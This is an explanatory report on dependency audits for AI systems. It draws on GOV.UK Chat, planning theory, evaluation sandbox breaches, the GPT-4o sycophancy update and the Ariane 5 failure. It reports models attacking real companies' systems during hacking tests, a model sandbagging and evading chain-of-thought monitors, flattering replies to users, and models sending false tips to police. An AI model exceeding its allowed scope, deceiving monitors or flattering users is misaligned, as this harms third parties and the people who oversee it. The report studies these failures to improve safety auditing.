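# Finding the load-bearing parts of an AI system: dependency audits and undocumented assumptions

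## What makes a part of an AI system load-bearing

A deployed AI system consists of a trained model and everything an organisation puts around it: the software that runs the model, the instructions and documents given to it, filters, monitoring, human reviewers, outside suppliers, and the tests that led someone to approve the system. A part is load-bearing if its failure would overturn the conclusion that the system is safe, or would substantially raise the risk of harm. The term comes from building, where removing a load-bearing wall brings down the floor above. AI systems rarely come with a record of which parts are load-bearing. In a dependency audit, the auditor tries to produce one by working out which parts the system relies on and what evidence exists that each one is reliable.

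### The layers of one deployed system

GOV.UK Chat is a convenient example because the British government has published a lot about how it works. It answers questions about public services using the text of the GOV.UK website. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) announced its official launch in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026. Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reported that the app had 563,000 registered users.

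GOV.UK Chat is built around a language model, which is in effect a very large file of numbers (the weights) set by training. The model's developer made the training choices that shape which facts the model can supply and which requests it tends to refuse, and the Government Digital Service had no part in them. The first version of the service was an "OpenAI powered chatbot", according to *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). The latest runs on Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's Bedrock platform, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026). The government therefore now depends on two suppliers for the model that answers citizens' questions.

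Serving software runs the model on particular hardware to answer each question, and it gets little attention until it goes wrong. In August 2025, some requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model began going to servers configured for much longer inputs, and the answers got worse although the weights had not changed. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the fault affected about 0.8% of requests at first, then a routine load-balancing change raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. On Bedrock the share peaked at 0.18%, so customers' exposure to the fault depended heavily on how they reached the model.

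The model's inputs are also parts of the system. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the operator puts before the user's question. Retrieval is a search step that fetches relevant documents for the model to answer from. *GOV.UK Chat*, the technical record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes a database holding a filtered subset of GOV.UK pages. The model also receives the user's earlier messages, and *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) advises people to clear them when they change the subject, because this will make the answers more accurate. Many assistants also have tools, which are programs the model can call to do things such as send an email or run code. DSIT says GOV.UK Chat only provides summaries of guidance and plays no part in any decision.

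Safeguard layers surround these components to prevent or limit harm. During two pilots, the GOV.UK Chat team counted 508 attempts to jailbreak the assistant (to trick it into an inappropriate or harmful answer) and reports that its guardrails stopped every one. This is good but limited evidence, because the count includes only the attempts somebody recognised and does not separate the effect of a filter from that of the model's own trained refusals. OpenAI lists more safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* names trained refusals, system-level classifiers (smaller models that flag dangerous content), offline detection and the disruption of threats. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds isolation, or cutting a system off from networks and data it should not reach. Isolation matters more for a model that acts through tools than for one that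 summarises web pages.

People are also components of an AI system. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes live monitoring that flags possible safety and quality problems for human review. Users are a second set of reviewers, since every answer includes links and the app encourages them to check. Civil Service World reports that the Government Digital Service claims 90% accuracy in tests. If that figure carries over to live use, roughly one answer in ten contains an error, and the harm from those answers depends partly on whether users follow the links.

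The tests used for approval come last. The team compares answers with known correct ones, uses a second language model as a judge, has experts read conversation logs, and has run red teaming (deliberate attack by friendly testers) with the government's AI Security Institute and its Incubator for Artificial Intelligence. These tests don't change any of the system's answers, but the decision to launch depends on them. If the judge model passed wrong answers, the accuracy figure would still look good.

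### Dewar's definitions

In this report, a component is any part the system's behaviour depends on, whether software, model, data, configuration, supplier or person. A dependency exists when one component works as intended only if another does. An assumption is a statement about the system or its surroundings that must be true for a design or a safety claim to hold. In GOV.UK Chat, for example, the links are a component, and "people who get a doubtful answer follow the links" is an assumption.

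Usage in the field is looser than this. *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (2025) found that the machine-learning practitioners it studied had vague and inconsistent ideas of what an assumption is. *Synergy between Machine/Deep Learning and Software Engineering* (2020) surveyed 891 studies and found that they rarely used the term and that assumptions were hard to distinguish from requirements, risks and constraints. The survey adopts a common software definition of an assumption as something developers accept as true without evidence. The problem with this definition is that an assumption would stop being one as soon as somebody tested it, even though the system would depend on it just as much.

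Military planning offers a better starting point. James Dewar, a mathematician at the research institute RAND, began developing a method called Assumption-Based Planning with Morlie Levin in 1987, to help the US Army plan decades ahead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies an organisation's current operations or plans. Dewar and his colleagues deliberately left truth and evidence out of the definition. Their example is the claim that the Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks, which looks like a fact but is a judgment, because it rests on indirect measurement. The claim that a filter blocks 99% of attacks is also a judgment that looks like a fact.

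*Assumption-Based Planning* defines an assumption as important if "its negation would lead to significant changes" in an organisation's operations or plans. Dewar's 2002 book of the same title replaces "important" with "load-bearing" and describes such assumptions as the ones on which the plan's success most heavily rests. The new term helps because the test has little to do with how much an organisation cares about something. The Army had spent a great deal of money and energy preparing to fight alongside other nations' forces, but its operations would stay the same if it fought alone in some conflict, so the assumption that it would fight in combination was not important in this sense. The assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective was important, because the whole concept would fail without it.

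An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event would make it fail within the planning horizon, the furthest date the plan considers. Dewar and colleagues point out that without a horizon every assumption is vulnerable, because anything can change eventually. For an AI system, the sensible horizon is often short, perhaps the time until the next model change.

The method has five steps, here in the wording of Dewar's 2002 chapter titles:

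1. Identify the assumptions.
2. Identify those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.
3. Identify signposts, events that warn that an assumption is failing.
4. Develop shaping actions, which help the assumption to hold.
5. Develop hedging actions, which prepare the organisation for its failure.

Suppose a public body assumes that its supplier will keep offering the model version it tested. A retirement notice would be a signpost, a contract guaranteeing six months' warning would be a shaping action, and keeping a second model tested and ready would be a hedging action.

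Dewar's approach fits AI systems imperfectly. It deals with assumptions about the future, and in the Army work his team looked mainly for those about conditions the Army could not control. An auditor of an AI system also has to examine assumptions about the present and about things the operator controls, such as whether the filter is switched on.

### Documented, verified and load-bearing

Dewar's team found 23 assumptions in the Army's concept for future operations, 15 explicit and eight implicit. Of the sample they printed, they judged that only the implicit ones were arguably important. This is one document and the analysts' own judgment, so it would be rash to generalize from it. But it does show that an assumption's presence in a document is a poor guide to how much depends on it.

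A component or assumption can be documented, verified or load-bearing, and these three properties are easy to confuse. It is documented if a reviewer would find it in writing, and verified if tests or other evidence support it. Whether it is load-bearing depends on what would happen if it failed. Each property can be present or absent without the others, which gives eight combinations. The examples below are invented and describe a benefits office that uses an assistant much like GOV.UK Chat.

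| Documented | Verified | Load-bearing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The design document describes the output filter, and outside testers attacked it before launch. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The launch paper states that staff read every flagged conversation within a day. Nobody has measured it. |
| No | Yes | Yes | One engineer checks each week that draft policies stay out of the database. Only she knows about the check. |
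| No | No | Yes | The supplier runs a filter of its own that catches what the office's filter misses. Nobody at the office knows it exists. |
| Yes | Yes | No | Every release must pass 400 tests of a banned-word list. The classifier behind it catches all the same messages. |
| Yes | No | No | The system diagram includes an untested backup for usage statistics. |
| No | Yes | No | A developer confirmed that answers display properly on old phones and never wrote it up. |
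| No | No | No | A forgotten line in the system prompt sets the date format. |

The unmeasured promise about flagged conversations is probably the most misleading entry, because a reader who finds it in the launch paper is likely to take it as settled. The banned-word list is less important than it appears. As long as the classifier works, the office could delete the list and be no worse off. The list's four hundred passing tests look like a lot of safety evidence, but they should have been written for the classifier.

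*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed the frameworks in which AI developers set out how they will manage severe risks. One framework acknowledged that safety cases require many assumptions but did not list them. The review also gave examples of what a framework that relies on automated monitoring might have to assume: that the model's written reasoning is faithful to how it reaches its answers, that the testers who attack the monitor are skilled enough, and that the monitor and the model do not collude. If any of these is false, a clean monitoring record is much weaker evidence of safety.

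Engineers can also know about a component without knowing everything that depends on it. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that their software for Google's TPU chips sometimes dropped the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause. This exposed a different bug that the workaround had been masking, in which a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. Anyone on the team could have found the workaround and the original reason for it in the code, but nobody had recorded the second reason it mattered because nobody knew of one. The workaround was protecting the quality of answers, not safety, but a safeguard could depend on an old patch in the same way.

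"Verified" also needs care, because evidence applies to the version that was tested, and a test can reveal problems. OpenAI tested whether its monitors could catch Astra misbehaving by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. When testers pushed the model to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes got past them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade, and that Astra violates safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. The company calls the model's alignment (its disposition to behave as intended) the "primary lever" and monitoring an additional layer, and it judges Astra to be better aligned than its predecessor. But the load on one part depends on the state of the parts next to it, so if the monitors are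 weaker than before, more of the load falls on alignment, and a mistake in OpenAI's judgment of that alignment would be harder to catch.

### Inventory, audit and review

A dependency audit finds out what a system relies on and how anyone knows that those things hold. Organisations already keep records that look similar, such as software inventories, which list the packages, versions and suppliers in a system. In an assurance review, the reviewer starts from a finished safety argument, usually called a safety case or assurance case, and asks whether the evidence supports its conclusion. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes safety cases as structured justifications that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use.

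Anthropic's workaround shows how an inventory, an audit and a review differ. A complete inventory would have listed the compiler and its version, and would have been correct throughout. An auditor would have asked what else might break if the workaround were removed, and could have run the software without it to find out. A reviewer would have asked whether the company's evaluations could distinguish a working system from a broken one. Anthropic concedes that they missed the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

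An audit has six steps, in this order: map, surface, rank, test, review and maintain. Mapping comes first because nobody can ask which assumptions a component relies on before knowing that the component exists. Surfacing means writing down the unwritten assumptions, which takes its own techniques. Ranking comes next because a real system has far more assumptions than anyone can test, and it corresponds to Dewar's second step. Testing is the largest addition to his method. A planner in 1993 could not run an experiment on the next thirty years, but an operator can switch off a filter in a test environment and see what gets through. The results then go into a review of the whole safety argument. In practice, the steps don't always follow this order, because a test that fails in a surprising way usually means that the map was wrong.

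Maintenance is on the list because Assumption-Based Planning has no continuous review once the planning is over, a gap that Iley and Bil found when they compared it with standard risk management in *Towards a Proposed Process to Manage Assumptions during the In-Service Phase* (2015). Dewar's signposts cover part of that gap, and his team expected planners to carry the list of assumptions into the next planning cycle. But an AI system may change before then. In aerospace, rail or nuclear power, a safety justification stays largely fixed until the next design change or certification, whereas the supplier of an AI model can update it outside the control of the organisation that runs the system. Changes the operator chooses also mean rechecking assumptions. When GOV.UK Chat moved from OpenAI's technology to Claude, every assumption that rested on tests of the earlier model needed new evidence.

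## Incidents in which an unchecked part turned out to matter

Each of these three failures involved an unverified, load-bearing assumption. In 2026, several AI companies had their models' hacking skills tested in environments that the companies believed were cut off from the internet. In 2025, OpenAI changed the training of a ChatGPT model and had no test for the fault that resulted. The third failure, the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, did not involve AI. It is useful because an independent board examined the software, documents and recovered equipment, so the public record is much fuller than for either AI case.

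### The cyber evaluations run with Irregular

The company Irregular tests AI models for security risks before their developers release them. In its capture-the-flag exercises, a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. The developers switch off some of the model's safeguards to learn what it could do in an attacker's hands. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that its models kept their safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that normally prevent misuse. Anthropic says that this is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Without the classifiers, the evaluation relied more heavily on isolation from the internet to prevent harm.

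Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines they used had a live connection. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, which built the environment, and says that neither company knew about the misconfiguration. Since one company wrote the prompts and the other built the environment, each could easily have assumed that the other had checked that the machines were offline. This is a guess, because Anthropic's July account does not describe what the companies had told each other.

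On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A service that the sandbox was allowed to contact had turned out to be part of its boundary. On 23 July, Anthropic began searching 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found six affected runs in three incidents. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain matched the name of the exercise's fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software on the public internet, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. The earliest run dated from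 April. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

Six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, attacked real systems. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* likewise gives a rate of fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Open connections were almost certainly much more common than attacks, since a model making progress inside the exercise had little reason to look outside it. Watching for bad outcomes was therefore a poor way to find the fault, and Irregular adds that the logs of a hacking exercise are full of suspicious activity.

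A direct check would have taken much less effort. Anthropic concedes that carefully validating every internet path before the evaluations began would have helped expose the problem. An engineer can check a path with a boundary probe, which tries to reach an outside address from inside the test machine. This probably takes a few minutes per path, but someone has to repeat it whenever the environment changes.

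Anthropic's first search also assumed, without checking, that it had collected all the relevant transcripts. The company had relied on an AI agent to find the incidents so that it could disclose them quickly. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, Anthropic came across a set that the agent had missed. It reported in September that this set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and brought the total to seven runs. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model had accidentally disabled its own target and tried eight times to abandon the exercise. When it could not, it looked for another way to finish and broke into a third party's machine. A list of safeguards could easily leave out a working way for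 the model to give up.

The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, many of them from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. It found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, almost no other developer could run a search on this scale. Even so, less serious cases came out later. The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, citing Bloomberg, describes an October disclosure in which Anthropic said its models had sent the police a false tip about a murder and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department.

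Anthropic also changed its diagnosis. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. Its researchers had restarted the models from various points in the transcripts and edited the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 continued when the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model, which had stopped on its own in the original run, continued its attack in most of the re-runs, so the good outcome may have been luck. Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had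 authorised the attack.

The models' safety training, the other safeguard still in place during these tests, was weaker than it had looked. In a simulated reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how far a simulation can predict behaviour on real systems. It had never tested a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This seems right, and it means that safety in these tests depended mostly on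 the assumption that the environments were isolated.

Other developers had also relied on Irregular. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. Irregular had told OpenAI about the attack on 29 July, two days after Anthropic notified Irregular of Anthropic's own findings. Meta reported a breach of a company during an Irregular evaluation, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, and Google made a disclosure in September. One supplier's mistake had affected several competing laboratories, so comparing results with a competitor's would have given a laboratory little reassurance about containment if both sets came from Irregular.

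OpenAI's post also describes a case at the UK's AI Security Institute that looks similar but has a different cause. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would. It named the networks the models could attack but did not explain how they were allowed to use the open internet. It counted 19 events outside the scope of the test, two of which involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions there. A boundary probe would not have helped, because the testers already knew that the connection was open and were relying on the models to stay within scope. But the institute's monitoring did detect unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour of detection.

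Irregular's account focuses on the matching name. Its engineers usually check that a fictional company does not share a name with a real company or website, but the check missed a little-known domain. Irregular says much less about why the environment was connected to the internet. It says that realistic exercises sometimes need controlled internet access, and that it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. The short deadlines may partly explain why nobody tested the boundary, though Irregular does not offer them as an excuse.

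Irregular's account also conflicts with Anthropic's. Irregular traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different one. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that Irregular had given three incompatible explanations for the matching name: a failed process, an unavoidable limitation and a domain that became a problem only later. He also complained that an outside reader could not check anything in the post, which does not give the total number of incidents. Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests, according to an unnamed source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). It also plans to agree on each exercise's setup and assumptions with its customers and to document them. That would help, provided the document names someone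 who has to test them.

METR may be able to resolve some of these conflicts. For an initial eight weeks, its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. METR published a report on Anthropic's internal research on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the report was separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents. METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents by then.

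### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some of them relied on it for deeply personal advice.

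OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to how the company trains updates. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal has, so adding a new signal can reduce the influence of an existing one, even if the existing one is unchanged.

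Two changes that each pass testing alone can cause a failure together, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 2 points lower than a frank one, and user ratings score it 3 points higher. If the ratings have weight *w*, the flattering answer's overall advantage is 3*w* − 2, which is negative when *w* is below two thirds. Now suppose *w* starts at zero and two proposed changes would each add 0.4 to it. With either change alone, the flattering answer scores 0.8 points lower than the frank one, so a test would find nothing wrong. With both changes, *w* is 0.8 and the flattering answer scores 0.4 points higher.

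OpenAI believes that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The people who approved the update were therefore relying on the primary signal to keep limiting sycophancy, and on changes that worked separately to work together. It is unclear whether anyone had realised before the launch how much depended on the primary signal. The signal may have resembled Anthropic's workaround for its TPU software, which turned out to be doing more than anyone had recorded.

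None of OpenAI's deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. Its safety evaluations dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, not with models that agree too readily with ordinary users. The company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Researchers were also studying related issues such as emotional reliance. But none of this work had become part of the deployment process.

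OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update (tests on prepared datasets) generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small share of users and compares the results. But the A/B test was a weak check for flattery, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. If people give higher ratings to flattery, training pushes the model towards flattery, and the result then looks like an improvement in the A/B test.

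Some of the expert testers who tried the model before launch said it felt slightly off, although they did not name sycophancy and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good metrics, and it launched the model. It now says this was the wrong decision. Over the following weekend, user feedback and internal monitoring showed that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

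A simple check would have been to write a few hundred conversations in which the user says something false or proposes something unwise, run the old and new versions on them, and count how often each went along with the user. This requires no new training and no theory about reward signals. OpenAI has since added sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when the A/B results are good.

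Finding the cause would have taken more work, because OpenAI would have had to train versions of the model without the new signal and compare them. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no such experiment, so its claim that a weakened signal caused the problem is plausible but unproven. Its report that a test was missing is much less doubtful, since OpenAI was well placed to know and had little reason to make it up.

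### The first flight of Ariane 5

The European launcher Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 37 seconds after the ignition sequence started, it swerved off its path, and it broke up shortly afterwards. An independent inquiry board chaired by Lions traced the failure to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's movements and the direction in which it is pointing (Lions, 1996, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*). The system's design, especially its software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

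Part of that software aligned the equipment before lift-off. On Ariane 4 it also kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, so that a countdown interrupted in its last seconds could restart without another alignment of 45 minutes or more. Only one launch, Flight 33 in 1989, ever used this feature. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it for commonality with Ariane 4, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

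During those 40 seconds, the software converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. On Ariane 4's trajectory, the value always stayed well within the limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the value exceeded the limit and the software raised an error. The unit's processor then shut down, as the specification required after any error. The rocket's main computer read the unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

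The standby unit had failed a fraction of a second earlier. It ran identical software and underwent the same motion, which made this a common-cause failure. The shutdown rule reflected the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware faults, where it makes sense to switch off the faulty unit and use the other. In this case, the rule shut down two units whose hardware was healthy.

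The load-bearing assumption was that the horizontal value would stay small enough to convert. The engineers had analysed every operation that could cause an error and found seven variables at risk. To keep the computer's workload below 80%, they protected only four, reasoning that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Project partners at several contractual levels made this decision together. Lions found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, and no direct reference in the source code to a reason for the decision. The assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review" amid all the other documentation.

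Tests failed to expose the fault in Ariane 5's inertial reference system because of two decisions that seemed reasonable separately. First, the partners agreed to leave the rocket's trajectory out of the system's requirements. The supplier tested the equipment rigorously, in some respects beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to demand, but never against the new flight path. Second, the team responsible for simulating the whole flight had planned to include the real units, but decided in 1992 to use software models of them. It did so partly on the grounds that the earlier tests should have fully qualified the units. It also had practical reasons, such as the difficulty of generating sufficiently precise test signals, and the inquiry board accepted these as technically valid. But the full simulation now relied on the supplier's tests to cover Ariane 5's trajectory, which they had left out.

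The board says that a ground test could have found the fault. Engineers would have placed the unit on a turntable and fed it artificial acceleration signals based on the predicted flight. After the accident, investigators ran the software with the actual trajectory data and reproduced the failure. It might have taken even less work to calculate the horizontal value from Ariane 5's planned trajectory and compare it with the limit, but someone would first have had to notice that the Ariane 4 reasoning needed checking again.

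Two of the board's recommendations amount to parts of a dependency audit. It asked the project to identify every implicit assumption in the flight software and its justification documents about the values the equipment supplied, and to check each one against the restrictions on the equipment's use. It also wanted outsiders to join reviews and examine the substance of arguments, not merely confirm that the required checks had been done. Outside experts had already taken part in the project's reviews, so their presence alone was evidently not enough.

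### What the cases share

In all three cases, the organisation had changed something that the assumption depended on. Anthropic and OpenAI ran models without their usual classifiers, so they relied more on isolation. In the two older cases, OpenAI changed the balance of its reward signals, and the Ariane engineers put old software on a faster rocket. The evidence from before those two changes was sound for the original conditions but didn't cover the new ones.

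Writing things down did not help much either. Anthropic's prompts stated that there was no internet access, and OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. On Ariane, the partners had discussed the assumption and agreed on it. Each case lacked a test, and the work was split in a way that made it easy for nobody to run one. Irregular supplied the environments while Anthropic supplied the prompts, OpenAI's research on emotional reliance was not part of the deployment process, and each stage of Ariane's testing relied on another stage.

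These cases can't be used to estimate how often unverified assumptions fail, because they were included only where an assumption failed and somebody investigated and published the results. If a company never tests its network isolation and the isolation happens to work, there is no incident to report. Anthropic's figure of 141,006 runs doesn't solve this problem, because it counts runs, not assumptions. To estimate a failure rate, a researcher would have to list the unverified assumptions in a sample of systems before anything went wrong, then track how many fail.

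The missing checks also look easy partly because of hindsight. A boundary probe takes little work once someone has thought of it, but the same team could think of hundreds of other checks, and the Ariane reviews had resolved thousands of potential problems. An audit might not have caught the Ariane fault either, since the engineers had already identified the variable as one of seven at risk. They then accepted an argument about its safety margin without checking it against the new trajectory, and an auditor who asked only whether an analysis existed would have found no problem.

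## Mapping what the system depends on

A dependency map is a graph of a system's components, with an arrow, or edge, from each component to the ones it depends on. An auditor can usually build one faster by starting from a single harm or safety claim and working backwards than by listing everything the organisation runs, because most of what it runs has no bearing on any one harm.

### Working backwards from a disclosure

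Suppose a company runs a customer-support assistant on its website. Customers log in and ask about their orders, and a language model from an outside vendor writes the replies. For each question, the company's software searches a document store and gives the model what it finds. The store holds help pages, customers' records and support staff's notes on each case. The model needs the notes on the customer's own case because they contain the history of the problem, but the customer must not see them. A note might mention a suspicion of fraud or the largest refund staff may offer.

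The auditor starts by stating the harm precisely. "The assistant is insecure" is too vague to trace, but "a reply shows staff notes or another customer's records to a customer" is narrow enough. Other harms, such as an employee copying the whole data store, need their own maps.

The auditor then asks what must happen just before the harm, and what must happen before that. Confidential text can reach the customer's screen only if it is in the reply. It must first appear in the model's draft and then pass the output filter, which checks every draft and blocks any that reveals staff notes. The text almost certainly had to come from the documents the software gave the model, because the vendor did not train the model on the company's data.

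The system could show a customer either staff notes or another customer's records. Staff notes reach the model by design, so the company relies on the model to withhold them and on the filter to catch the model's mistakes. Other customers' records should never reach the model, and an access rule in the store keeps them out. If that rule is wrong, no later step is likely to catch the error. The model would treat another customer's invoice as this customer's and quote it, and the filter would probably let it through because it looks like any other invoice.

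Let M be the event that the model reveals staff notes, F the event that the filter misses them, and S the event that the store's access rule is wrong. Disclosure, D, is then

D = (M and F) or S

The formula slightly overstates the risk, since a wrong rule discloses nothing until somebody's question fetches the wrong record. It also leaves out rarer causes of disclosure, such as a bug in the company's software that swaps two customers' conversations. The map should also show that the filter runs on the same vendor's model, with different instructions.

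### Components and edges

Next, the auditor lists the components on each route and asks what each one needs to work. The right-hand column below contains the edges.

| Component | Job | Works as intended only if |
|---|---|---|
| Answering model | Writes the draft and withholds staff notes | The system prompt identifies the notes as confidential, and the vendor's serving layer runs the model correctly |
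| Output filter | Blocks drafts that reveal staff notes | The support software sends it every draft, its prompt and threshold suit those drafts, and the vendor's model and serving layer work |
| Access rule | Keeps other customers' records out of the search | The login service identifies the customer correctly, and an administrator keeps the rule up to date |
| Support software | Passes text between the other components | Its configuration names the right model, prompts and filter |
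| Vendor's serving layer | Runs the model for both the drafts and the filter | The vendor's hardware, software and routing work |
| Pre-launch tests | Measure how often the model and the filter fail | The test environment matches the live one, and the person marking the results can recognise a disclosure |

The tests are on the map because the company's belief that M and F are rare depends on them.

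The map also includes people. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe AI systems in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* as typically combining models with traditional software, hardware and human operators. They also point out that staff can't oversee an AI system properly if they don't feel safe disagreeing with it. So if the company added human review of flagged replies, the auditor would need to add a box labelled "human review" and draw edges from it to whatever gives the reviewers the time and authority to stop a reply.

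An auditor could keep asking what each component needs forever, so it makes sense to stop at a component whose failure cannot lead to the harm. If the power fails, for example, the system produces no replies and so discloses nothing. The auditor will also have to stop where the company cannot see any further, as with the vendor's hardware, but should write "unknown" on the map instead of leaving a blank.

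### Undeclared consumers and entanglement

The edges on a dependency map are generally harder to find than the components. Machine-learning engineers described this problem well before chat assistants became common. In 2015, Sculley and colleagues, most of them at Google, published *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. Technical debt is the extra work that developers' shortcuts create later. Two of the forms described in the paper, undeclared consumers and entanglement, amount to edges missing from the map.

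An undeclared consumer is a system that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the people who maintain the model. This can easily happen when outputs are logged where other teams can read them. Suppose the company's returns team finds the log of draft replies and starts using the drafts in its own emails to customers. Those drafts have not been through the filter, so the emails could disclose confidential text. An auditor who only worked backwards from the assistant's replies would miss this. The auditor should also trace one step forwards from every component that holds confidential text to find out what else reads from it.

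Entanglement means the parts of a machine-learning system affect each other so much that nobody can change one in isolation. Sculley and colleagues summarised this as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the company rewrites the system prompt to make the assistant friendlier, the model may become more willing to share what is in the notes. It may also phrase its drafts differently, so a filter threshold the company chose using the old drafts may no longer be right. In practice, the filter's threshold depends on the wording of the answering model's prompt, although the table has no edge for that dependency.

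Later evidence suggests that organisations still find these connections hard to trace. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with ten practitioners, who described current ways of tracing the parts of an AI system as ad hoc and inadequate. An engineer at a startup said that their company usually put off documentation and later had to spend time explaining things. The researchers recruited this small sample through their own contacts, and practice may have improved since the interviews in 2022 and 2023.

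### What AI bills of materials record

The company may already have part of the list in a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable inventory of the components in a piece of software. SBOMs are mainly used for security. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, an organisation can search its SBOMs to see whether it is affected.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published the most recent general guidance, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, in July 2026 with 17 partner organisations. It defines a dependency as a relationship in which one component is necessary for another to operate, which is almost exactly what a dependency map needs. But in practice, the only relationship it covers is one component including another. The support assistant's access rule depends on the login service without including it, so an auditor who copied the edges from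 an SBOM would miss that dependency. The guidance also lets SBOM authors leave out files that aren't code, although they may include configuration files that matter for security. A system prompt is ordinary text, so it could be missing from an SBOM that meets every requirement.

One of CISA's rules requires an author to state whether missing information is unknown or being withheld, and any dependency map would benefit from the same rule. The support company could ask its vendor to follow it for the serving layer. Either answer would be useful, though it is more worrying if the vendor doesn't know.

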